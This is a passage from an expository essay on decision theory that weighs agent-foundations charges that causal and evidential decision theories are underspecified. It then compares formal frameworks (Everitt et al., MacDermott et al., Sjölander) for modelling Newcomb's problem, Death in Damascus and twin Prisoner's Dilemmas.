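- a reading of the supposition, either that this very function has a different output or that the agent uses a different function, and in the second case a time from which she uses it;
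- the predictor's accuracy and a utility scale in dollars, as in EDT.

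## The agent-foundations charge that philosophical theories are underspecified

Like functional decision theory (FDT), causal decision theory (CDT) in Pearl's version relies on a graph that the theory does not supply. Soares and Fallenstein made this complaint about CDT in 2014, four years before Schwarz published his referee report, writing that "CDT is underspecified". They wanted a definition that identifies the best act available to an agent, given a description of the agent and its environment. They concluded that neither CDT nor evidential decision theory (EDT) provides one.

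### Where the acts and states come from

A decision table begins with a list of acts. These are easy to list for a walker with an umbrella, but harder for a machine described only in physical terms. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program, described by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in 2002, that evolved electronic circuits. In a simulation, it would have produced a circuit that oscillates. On real hardware, it turned the tracks on its own circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. Anyone listing the program's possible acts in advance would probably have left out "receive radio signals".

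Pearl's rule requires a graph with a single variable for the agent's act. A detailed description of a robot lists transistors instead, and the rule doesn't determine which of them make up the act. Soares and Fallenstein admit that a modeler can usually draw a boundary around the act, but doing so may discard important details. In their example, a machine might overheat, and some acts require more computation than others. A graph with no variables below the level of the act would leave out this danger. A richer graph could probably include it, but they knew of no general way to construct one.

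*Embedded Agency* explains the difficulty with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which is a function from button presses to pictures, so he can look for the input with the best output. Emmy is part of the world she wants to change, so her choice is a fact about that world, and she has no ready-made function from acts to outcomes. A theorist who tries out different agents on a decision problem has already divided the world into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent", and according to *Embedded Agency*, making that division is most of the work.

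Even a very exact theory can take the division between agent and environment for granted. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, considers every program that might be generating its observations and rewards. It gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for 1/1,024 as much, and it picks the acts with the highest expected total reward. AIXI doesn't need anyone to draw a causal graph, but its formula treats agent and environment as separate things that exchange only acts, observations and rewards. AIXI is also uncomputable, while all the environments it considers are computable, so it can't consider a world that contains AIXI itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out to formalize the failures that critics allege and to prove that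 they occur, concentrating on a variant that predicts its own acts together with its observations.

Philosophers can answer that a theory of choice has a limited purpose. CDT evaluates acts given the agent's opinions about what depends on what, and she gets those opinions from science and everyday experience. Savage likewise left the choice of a small world to judgment. This division of labor is fair, but some theorists on the philosophers' side also think it lets theories assume too much. The economist Peter Hammond observes that normative models usually assume "a complete and correctly specified decision model". In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (2025), he considers decision trees that grow over time in ways nobody can model accurately in full detail. This helps with possibilities the agent hadn't foreseen, but not with identifying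 acts in a physical system made of transistors.

FDT's supporters depend on the same division of labor. *Cheating Death in Damascus* "loosely" follows Savage's model, and Yudkowsky and Soares take their graph as given. In comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski doubts that a causal graph is always easier to learn than the kind FDT needs. Demski's example is a robot that repeatedly plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. Demski suspects that the robot would more easily conclude that it controls the simulation than that the two run on separate computers and are causally independent.

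Randomizing is the usual way to expose a misleading correlation, but if the robot picks its acts with a random-number program, the copy will run the same program and get the same numbers, so the experiment will seem to confirm that the robot controls the copy. The robot would need a physical source of randomness that the copy lacks. Demski's doubt therefore seems justified. A causal theorist can still hold that the robot has reached a false conclusion from limited evidence, and that CDT correctly evaluates its acts given that conclusion.

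### How an agent comes to face the problem

Demski also wants anyone who poses a decision problem to have in mind a "construction", a well-specified and repeatable way of putting agents into that problem. We can then judge a theory by how well agents that follow it do across all the situations the construction might produce.

In MacAskill's bomb case, an agent knows that the left box holds a bomb, and she can pay $100 to take the right one instead. MacAskill argues that she should pay. He appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent who is certain what state she is in, and what each act will bring her, to choose the act with the highest utility. Demski objects that the story gives the predictor an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, and so allows for other ways things might have gone. On this view, an agent who takes the left box and burns is like a gambler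 who made a good bet and lost at a trillion trillion to one. The comparison is imperfect because the agent, unlike the gambler, can still choose differently.

According to Demski, the argument for taking the left box doesn't depend on exotic counterfactuals. Anyone who puts the case into Savage's framework must either leave out the predictor or evaluate the choice by the prior, and Demski thinks Savage's theory would then endorse the left box. This is true for one choice of states. Suppose the predictor's simulation sees a bomb, and the agent will take the left box if she finds it empty. She has to choose a policy for what to do if she sees a bomb.

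| On seeing a bomb | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | No cost | Burn to death |
| Take the right box | Pay $100 | No cost |

With these states, taking the left box has higher expected utility unless burning is astronomically bad. But the states could also be the contents of the box.

| On seeing a bomb | Bomb in left box | No bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | Burn to death | No cost |
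| Take the right box | Pay $100 | No cost |

Now the right box dominates. Both tables describe the same construction, and as in Newcomb's problem, Savage's axioms don't determine which to use. Specifying a construction removes the ambiguity about what the simulation sees, but it doesn't settle the central dispute.

A construction doesn't settle what the agent cares about either. If the simulation sees exactly what she sees, she can't tell whether she is the simulation. A commenter on MacAskill's post points out that a selfish agent might reason that taking the left box is harmless if she is the simulation and fatal if she isn't, and so take the right one. Updateless decision theory (UDT) can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". The commenter considers this a problem for a theory about people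 but not for the design of an AI.

Schwarz rejects the demand itself, because he thinks how an agent got into a situation usually has no bearing on what she should do in it. *Coherent Care*, a LessWrong post, calls the agent's situation at the moment of choice a "decision-point" and distinguishes it from a "decision problem". For Schwarz, the decision-point is all there is to evaluate. The agent knows about the bomb and what will happen if she takes each box, so on his view CDT and EDT both have everything they need. Only a theory that ranks policies needs the missing construction.

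People who follow the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs can miss out on profitable bets. In a comment on MacAskill's post, a MIRI employee imagines a predictor offering a bet on a fair coin, in which the bettor receives $2 for a win and owes $1 for a loss. The predictor pays only people who it forecasts would pay if they lost. Someone who would pay gains 50 cents on average, while someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay after losing and so never wins anything. MacAskill can accept this as a reason to be the sort of person who pays, without accepting that paying is the rational act.

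Demski's demand has more force against the smoking lesion problem, which philosophers use to test EDT. In this problem, smoking is harmless but correlates with a lesion that causes cancer, and EDT supposedly recommends not smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what population the correlation comes from. If everyone in it followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking couldn't correlate with the lesion. The correlation must come from people who decide differently, and the agent must not know that she differs from them. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and recommend abandoning it. Someone who cares only about the decision-point should take this objection seriously, because EDT's recommendation depends on the agent's conditional probabilities, which are misleading in this story.

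Some decision problems describe a situation that not every agent could face. If the predictor in the bomb case never made mistakes, an agent who would take the left box even with a bomb in it would never see a bomb there. For cases like this, Demski cites MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange between Soares and an anonymous correspondent. Demski counts it in a theory's favor if following the theory makes a bad situation impossible. Schwarz avoids the issue by assuming that predictors can make mistakes, so followers of any theory can end up facing the choice.

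### Acts that have probability zero

EDT evaluates an act A using the probability of each outcome B given A, which is ordinarily defined as P(A and B)/P(A). If an agent is certain that she won't perform A, this ratio is 0/0. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic agent gives probability zero to every act except the one it will perform, so EDT can't compare that act with any other.

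In Yudkowsky and Soares's formulation, EDT ignores acts with probability zero. An agent who is certain that she will take $1 instead of $100 therefore takes the $1. In Newcomb's problem, she takes one box or both, whichever she is certain she will take. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with noticing in 1977 that extreme enough priors can make such an agent do anything.

Schwarz rejects two assumptions in this argument. One is that any number is greater than an undefined value, which would make EDT recommend taking the $1. He is right that nobody has a reason to believe this. If the value of taking $100 were undefined, EDT would give no recommendation, which is a different defect from giving a foolish one.

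The other assumption is that the value is undefined. Schwarz says that many people, "from Kolmogoroff to Hajek", have argued otherwise. On theories like Popper's, which Joyce recommended to evidential theorists, an agent can be certain that she won't take the $100 and still be certain that she would have $100 *given* that she took it. In Newcomb's problem, however, the laws of such a theory permit any probability that the opaque box is full given an act she is certain not to perform. The theory makes EDT's formula meaningful, but the figures of 0.99 and 0.01 still have to come from the story.

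It also doesn't cover an agent that can prove what it will do. If a program provably takes one box, "this program takes both boxes" is a mathematical falsehood. In Popper's theory every statement has probability 1 given a contradiction, so the opaque box would be certainly full and certainly empty. Demski concludes that an evidential theorist needs either an account of how to suppose a provable falsehood or a convincing argument that no computable agent can be in this position. One way out is the reading that Schwarz and Kocurek suggested for FDT, on which "I take both boxes" is true in possible worlds where the agent runs a different program. Popper's theory then applies again because the condition is possible.

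A little uncertainty about the act isn't enough to make EDT sensible. In Yudkowsky and Soares's cosmic ray problem, an agent can take $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice. If that happens, she needs a $1,000 medical check-up. Suppose she is nearly certain that she will take the $1. Given that she takes the $100, a ray has almost certainly struck her, so under EDT, taking it is worth about −$900. An agent who follows EDT therefore takes the $1, as she expected. EDT gives a definite verdict here, so the case is evidence that the theory is wrong, not underspecified. A causal theorist takes the $100, because her choice doesn't influence cosmic rays.

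People can deliberate about acts they know they won't perform. *Embedded Agency* observes that someone offered $5 or $10 may think "I'd have to be blind" to take the $5, yet still see that taking it would be worse. Philosophers are still working on how prediction and decision fit together. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) notes that much of the discussion concerns unhappy cases such as Professor Procrastinate, who predicts that he won't write a review he has strong reason to write. She turns to cases where people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do, as most people would predict that they'd take the $10. *Decision and foreknowledge* argues that agents should not always take their foreknowledge for granted when deliberating. If an agent sets aside her prediction of her own act, EDT's ratio is defined again, but the theory then needs a rule for what else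 she should set aside.

### Whether CDT supposes something impossible

FDT's critics object that it requires agents to suppose mathematical falsehoods, and Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar objection to CDT. A two-boxer argues that, with the forecast held fixed, taking the second box always adds $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she is imagining a different act while her decision function stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. They add that each way of supposing acts has its own notion of dominance, so the two-boxer's argument only restates CDT.

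Schwarz responds to the claim about the decision function by asking, "Who says that?" He argues that when a causal theorist considers what would happen if she took one box, her decision function outputs one-boxing in the scenario she considers. He thinks this is certainly true of the theories of Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms, and plausibly of Pearl's. Lewis's formula supports him. It uses worlds in which the agent takes one box and the opaque box is empty, and these are possible with a 99% predictor because they are worlds where the predictor has made a mistake.

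The answer is less straightforward if the predictor is perfect because it runs the agent's own program on the same input. The program can't return two different results, so the agent can take one box and find it empty only if something goes wrong. A causal theorist can suppose that the agent's hardware departed from the program just after the forecast. That is possible, but then the act she evaluates isn't the program's output. This hardly matters for a person, but Yudkowsky and Soares have a point when the problem identifies the agent with its program.

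Demski once argued more broadly that because physics is mathematics, causal counterfactuals must ultimately be mathematical ones. A commenter replied that we can describe a physical system by equations and ask what would follow if its state suddenly changed. That question has a definite answer even though the change would violate the system's laws. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

### Whether a criterion has to be computable

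Philosophers can answer complaints of this kind by saying that a criterion of rightness need not be something an agent can run. MacAskill draws a comparison with chess, where checkmate determines who has won, but a player needs other rules, such as not bringing the queen out too early.

This defense succeeds against the demand for a usable program, and agent-foundations researchers mostly accept it. Soares and Fallenstein say that the ideal process they want to define "could not be run". They excuse their own algorithm's need for a halting oracle because the algorithm is meant as a definition. *Embedded Agency* likewise sides with a theorist whose abstract model is too slow to use, against a programmer who complains about it. These researchers want a definition because engineers who can't state what the best decision is, even in theory, probably aren't ready to build a machine that approximates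 it.

The reply fails when the criterion itself gives no verdict. The rules of chess settle whether a position is checkmate, even if a player can't find the winning move. But if EDT defines conditional probabilities as ratios, it gives no verdict on an act with probability zero, because even an unlimited computer couldn't divide zero by zero. Pearl's version of CDT also gives no verdict until someone supplies a causal graph.

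CDT can fall short even with a graph. In a problem that Gibbard and Harper popularized, Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people perfectly, has already written down where to find him. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000. Let p be the man's credence that he will stay, which is also his credence that Death will be in Damascus. CDT then gives

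U(stay) = 1,000,000(1 − p)

U(flee) = 1,000,000p − 1,000.

If p is 0.9, fleeing is worth $899,000 and staying $100,000, so he should flee. But once he expects to flee, p is close to zero and he should stay. The formula gives each act a value at every p, but it doesn't determine which p to use. Joyce proposes that the man deliberate until the two acts are equally good, which happens when p is 0.5005. This proposal completes the criterion and isn't meant to make CDT easier to compute. EDT and FDT recommend staying, since he will die in either city and staying saves $1,000.

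Idealization can also make a criterion irrelevant to the agents it is meant to judge. *Embedded Agency* warns that whatever makes a model intractable may also make it too unlike the thing it models. AIXI, for example, has to be much larger than its world. Similarly, a standard that assumes logical omniscience would count staking one's savings on a distant digit of π as rational whenever the guess was correct. Joyce asks whether an act is rational given the agent's beliefs, whereas this standard would reward a lucky guess.

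### Whether proof-based agents meet the same demand

Proof-based agents meet part of the demand, since they can find their own copies in a world program without anyone labeling the copies. But Soares and Fallenstein still give their algorithm the world program and the list of policies, and they explicitly set aside how to identify the available acts and what counts as an observation. Such a list would omit the radio that Bird and Layzell's program built, just as a philosopher's table would. Someone also has to decide which parts of the physical world are agents. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent, but they have no definition that settles the question.

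They make the same charge against their own side, calling the graphical version of UDT underspecified "like CDT". They say its graph is significantly harder to construct because it must separate algorithms from the physical processes that carry them out. The proof-based version needs no graph because it starts from a world that is already a program. Such a program may exist for a software agent in a simulated environment. For a person facing Newcomb's problem, someone has to write it, which takes the same kind of judgment a philosopher uses to choose the states for a decision table.

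## Attempts at a shared formal language

Philosophers and agent-foundations researchers model Newcomb's problem in different notations, so it is hard to tell whether they disagree about the model or about the rule for choosing. Papers from 2015, 2023 and 2026 each express rival theories in a single notation. These papers show exactly where the theories diverge, but the modeler's choices still determine the answer.

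### An agent inside its environment

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, apply evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) to an agent that is part of its environment and acts repeatedly. Their model contains a hidden state s, which includes facts about the agent that she can't see, an act a, and a percept e, which is what she observes after acting. The hidden state influences both the act and the percept:

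P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a).

The two theories then differ in a single factor. EDT weights each hidden state by its probability given the act, while CDT, which uses Pearl's do-operator, ignores what the act reveals:

EDT: P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

CDT: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the opaque box is full, and Everitt and colleagues give each possibility a probability of 1/2. With a 99% predictor, the two formulas give the familiar values, so EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both. The arrow from s to a has to stand in for whatever the predictor noticed about the agent, because taken literally it means that a full box makes her take one box.

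When an agent acts repeatedly, EDT splits into two theories. An action-evidential agent treats only her next act as evidence about the hidden state, while a policy-evidential agent treats her whole plan as evidence. Everitt and colleagues prove that CDT does not split, because setting a causal agent's later acts by intervention reveals nothing about the hidden state and so can't change what she expects to observe next.

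An example involving a parasite that makes people fond of cats shows how action-evidential and policy-evidential agents differ. Half of all agents have the parasite, and an agent can see a doctor, who will cure her but at a loss of 4 units of utility. If she stays at home, she always meets a kitten if she is healthy, and meets one with probability 0.2 if she is infected. Infected agents pet kittens 80% of the time and healthy ones 20% of the time. Petting adds 1 unit of utility, and the illness subtracts 10. Both evidential agents would refuse to pet the kitten, because petting is evidence of infection. The action-evidential agent values staying at home at −4.3, so she sees the doctor. The policy-evidential agent already counts her plan not to pet as evidence that she is healthy, so she values staying at home at −3.5 and doesn't see the doctor.

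This disagreement depends on a choice in the model that has no effect. An agent who falls ill without meeting a kitten must still choose a second act, and the model gives each option a probability of 1/2. Conditioning on a plan that includes one of those options therefore halves the weight of the cases in which she falls ill this way. Without this choice, the policy-evidential agent would value staying at home at about −5.1, and she too would see the doctor. The two definitions differ, but this example is poor evidence of how much the difference matters.

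Two variants of Newcomb's problem reveal other drawbacks. In one, before the prediction is made, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. A CDT agent signs, because the contract causes the predictor to forecast one-boxing, and she ends up with $700,000 instead of an expected $501,000. In the other, she may look into the opaque box for free. Both kinds of evidential agent refuse, because they would take both boxes once they knew what was inside. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither EDT nor CDT is the final answer.

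Everitt and colleagues also say that the modeler must decide how to divide uncertainty between the hidden state and chance, and that finding a general principle for doing so is an open problem. For example, suppose the modeler treats the contents of the opaque box as a chance result that follows the act, with the same probabilities as before. The probabilities of everything the agent could observe stay the same, and so does EDT's recommendation. But CDT now gives each act the same value as EDT does, so it also recommends taking one box. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that their graphs leave out the logical link between two agents that run the same source code.

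### Nodes for how each variable is determined

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, express functional decision theory (FDT) in the same notation. They add a second node for each ordinary variable, called its mechanism, which fixes the variable's probabilities given its other causes. The mechanism of the agent's act D is her decision rule, R, which specifies what she would do after each possible observation. The mechanism of the forecast is the predictor's forecasting method.

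In their graph of Newcomb's problem, R has an arrow to the act and another to the predictor's method, which in turn has an arrow to the forecast. No arrow connects the act and the forecast directly. The theories now differ in what they do to the graph:

- EDT conditions on D. The act is evidence about R, which is evidence about the forecast, so the agent takes one box.
- CDT sets D, which cuts the arrow from R to D. The act then provides no information about the forecast, and she takes both boxes.
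- FDT sets R, which changes both the act and the forecast, so she takes one box.

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem helps separate features that FDT combines. The agent sees what is in both boxes, and the predictor puts in the million only if it forecasts that she would take just one box on seeing it. EDT and CDT agents condition on what they see, so they take both boxes and average $11,000. An agent who follows the rule of taking only the million-dollar box when it is full averages $990,010. FDT selects this rule because it evaluates R without conditioning on the observation, a feature called updatelessness. An updateless version of CDT would also take one box, so this case doesn't require any special notion of logical dependence.

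The other problem is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents with the same source code. If setting the agent's rule R means changing what one physical machine does, the other machine is unaffected, so the agent should defect. If it means changing how the code behaves wherever it runs, the graph needs an arrow from R to the twin's rule, and the agent should cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues call this second kind of graph logical-causal. Their two distinctions yield six theories.

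| Theory | What it does | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act and observations | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Sets the act, conditions on observations | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | As CDT, in a logical-causal graph | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Sets the rule | One box | One box | Defect |
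| FDT | Sets the rule, in a logical-causal graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The framework can also show that a problem is badly posed. Suppose the predictor in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem forecasts the agent's act, and she takes one box only when she sees that the million is missing. Every forecast about her is then wrong, so the predictor can't be 99% accurate. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the contradiction by requiring that forecasts depend on the agent's rule, which includes what she would do if she saw a full box.

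MacDermott and colleagues also specify what evidence each theory needs. To apply EDT, someone could watch similar agents and record their acts and payoffs. To apply CDT, an experimenter could assign acts at random, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignments. Nobody has a comparable method for FDT, even in principle, a gap that Yudkowsky and Soares had left. MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless EDT as a probable substitute because it needs only correlations between rules and results.

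### Separating beliefs from facts

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, objects that decision theorists often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He faults Joyce for saying that CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, and Levinstein and Soares for saying that EDT is, when neither work gives a formal measure of performance. He also objects that Levinstein and Soares give their agent a credence function without explaining how it relates to the objective facts. The complaint about performance is fair against anyone who argues from results. It is weaker against Joyce, who asks whether an act is rational given the agent's beliefs and can answer without knowing whether those beliefs are true.

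Sjölander's alternative uses structural equations. Each variable is a function of its listed causes and an error term, which covers everything else that affects it. An agent is one setting ε of all the error terms, and the distribution of these settings represents a population. To find U(a), the utility that would result from act a, the modeler replaces the equation for the act with the value a and leaves the error terms unchanged.

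He then adds a variable D for the decision theory an agent follows and another, M, for her subjective model of the world. This lets him distinguish what she expects from what is true on average. The theories choose the act a that maximizes the following quantities:

- EDT: E(U | A = a; M), the average utility she expects among people who perform a.
- CDT: E(U(a); M), the average utility she expects if everyone performed a.
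- Personal decision theory (PDT), which Sjölander proposes: E(U(a, ε) | ε; M), the utility she expects for herself if she performed a.

Suppose that 60% of people would get a utility of 1 from smoking and 0 from not smoking, and the rest would get 0 from smoking and 1 from not smoking. If everyone knew these figures and followed CDT, they would all smoke, and their average utility would be 0.6. If everyone followed PDT and knew which group they were in, the average would be 1.

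Sjölander measures a theory's performance by E(U(d)), the average utility if a policymaker made the whole population follow theory d, for example through education. His optimality theorem assumes that agents have correct models of whatever their theory tells them to maximize, and that a person's decision theory affects her utility only through her act. Under these assumptions, CDT does at least as well as any theory that prescribes the same act to everyone, and PDT does at least as well as any theory.

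The theorem depends almost entirely on the first assumption, which means that a PDT agent knows exactly what she would get from each act. Normally nobody can have this information, as Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) explain in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. A physician sees whether a patient survives the treatment she received, but never what would have happened under the other one. So no physician can directly follow a policy of giving a drug to exactly the patients who would benefit. The theorem doesn't cover an agent who can only estimate her own prospects.

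PDT may also be less new than it seems. Lewis's version of CDT already concerns how the things an agent cares about depend on her own act, and Sjölander suspects that other authors have understood CDT in this personal way. He also says the potential of structural equations in decision theory appears unexplored, but *Structural Decision Theory* (2021) had already recommended structural models as a more general framework for rational choice.

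### Newcomb's problem for a policymaker

In Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem, the forecast depends on the agent's decision theory, D, and on personal traits such as age and education. He draws an arrow from D to the forecast because a predictor might observe things that the agent's theory influences, such as eye movements or brain activity. CDT and PDT agents take both boxes, and EDT agents take one if the predictor is accurate enough.

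Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast if the policymaker imposes CDT instead of EDT. With the usual payoffs, the average gain from imposing CDT is

$1,000 − $1,000,000 × Δ.

CDT therefore does better only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor looks only at age and education, imposing a theory doesn't change the forecast, and CDT gains $1,000. If the predictor is 99% accurate whichever theory people follow, Δ is 0.98 and CDT loses $979,000. The optimality theorem for PDT doesn't apply, because D now affects the payoff through both the forecast and the act.

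Sjölander adds that a randomizing theory might do better still. For example, suppose the predictor runs two independent simulations and forecasts two-boxing only if the theory two-boxes in both. A theory that two-boxes with probability p then averages 1,000p + 1,000,000(1 − p²) dollars. The best p is 0.0005, which earns 25 cents more on average than always taking one box.

This comparison of theories is clear, but it applies causal reasoning to the policymaker's choice of what to teach. A causal decision theorist could advise teaching EDT and still hold that two-boxing is the rational act.

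### Dependence between two computations

None of the three frameworks derives the dependence between two computations. Everitt and colleagues omit such links, MacDermott and colleagues draw an arrow from one twin's rule to the other's, and Sjölander draws one from the decision theory to the forecast. Sjölander's arrow is an ordinary causal one, since the agent's theory can leave physical traces for the predictor to find, but this explanation doesn't apply to two copies of a program that have no contact.

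Such copies are especially hard to represent with structural equations. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, point out that these models by definition keep the error terms and all untouched equations the same in the actual and the counterfactual world. If each copy has its own equation, replacing one equation leaves the other copy's behavior unchanged. Their own framework leaves the modeler to choose how much information the two worlds share, from none to the maximum.

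Some work on mechanised graphs derives arrows. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024), a player's decision rule receives an arrow from any mechanism relevant to that player's best response. A modeler could treat Newcomb's predictor as a player who is rewarded for correct forecasts. The predictor's best forecast would then depend on the agent's decision rule, which would give the needed arrow from the agent's rule to the predictor's. But this assumes that the predictor can respond to the agent's actual rule, which is what the arrow was supposed to represent.

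Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, use a diagram with no arrow between act and forecast. The two vary separately, and an equality constraint then discards every case in which they differ. The constraint is symmetric, so it doesn't imply that either one controls the other, but the modeler has to add it. The framework covers only EDT, and it recommends one box even when both boxes are transparent, whereas EDT takes both in MacDermott and colleagues' table. These two precise definitions of EDT differ because Di Lavore and Román condition only on the act, while MacDermott and colleagues also condition on what the agent sees.

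Another approach replaces logical dependence with uncertainty about who is choosing. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, and that on a functionalist view of consciousness the agent couldn't tell whether she was the simulation. Suppose she gives each possibility a credence of 1/2 and cares how much the real participant receives. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to add $1,000,000; if she isn't, it costs her $1,000. CDT then favors taking one box by an expected $499,500. Neal recommends taking both boxes when the predictor relies on statistical patterns.

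*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) develops the idea for decision problems in general. It starts with a dependence function, which specifies how something else in the problem responds to the agent's policy, and then constructs simulated copies that produce the same response. In one example, a majority vote among three copies sets the odds. This construction makes the dependence causal, but the dependence function is given as part of the problem. The approach also requires accepting that the simulations count as the agent.

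*Factored space models* (Garrabrant and Wache, 2024) offers an alternative to causal graphs, which generally cannot satisfy both standard conditions relating arrows to probabilities when some variables are deterministic functions of others. It replaces the arrows with a space divided into factors. The paper defines structural independence and proves that it holds exactly when two variables are statistically independent in every distribution that factorizes over the space. To apply this to two copies of a program, a modeler would first have to choose the factors, and so decide whether the copies have one in common.

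*Operationalizing FDT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the most direct proposal for replacing the hand-drawn arrow. Roughly, it proposes that two mathematical facts depend on each other if their shortest proofs share structure. It extends the test to heuristic arguments, since people are often confident of a statement without a proof. The test seems to give the right result for two copies of a program, because proofs about their outputs would follow the same calculation. It also works when the agent already knows both facts, so she doesn't have to be modeled as ignorant of them.

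Sharing structure is symmetric, while FDT requires an arrow from the agent's output to the forecast. Proofs in arithmetic also tend to share some steps, so someone would have to decide how much overlap counts. The shortest proof of a statement also depends on the proof system. The post's author still wants to check whether the resulting graphs match intuition.

To get an answer to Newcomb's problem from one of these shared frameworks, someone has to supply:

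- in Everitt and colleagues' model, a division of uncertainty between the hidden state and chance, which decides what CDT recommends;
- in MacDermott and colleagues' graphs, an arrow from the agent's rule to the predictor's method, and a decision about whether to condition on the act, set the act or set the rule;
- in Sjölander's equations, the effect of a person's decision theory on the forecast, and a reason to judge theories by their average results in a population.
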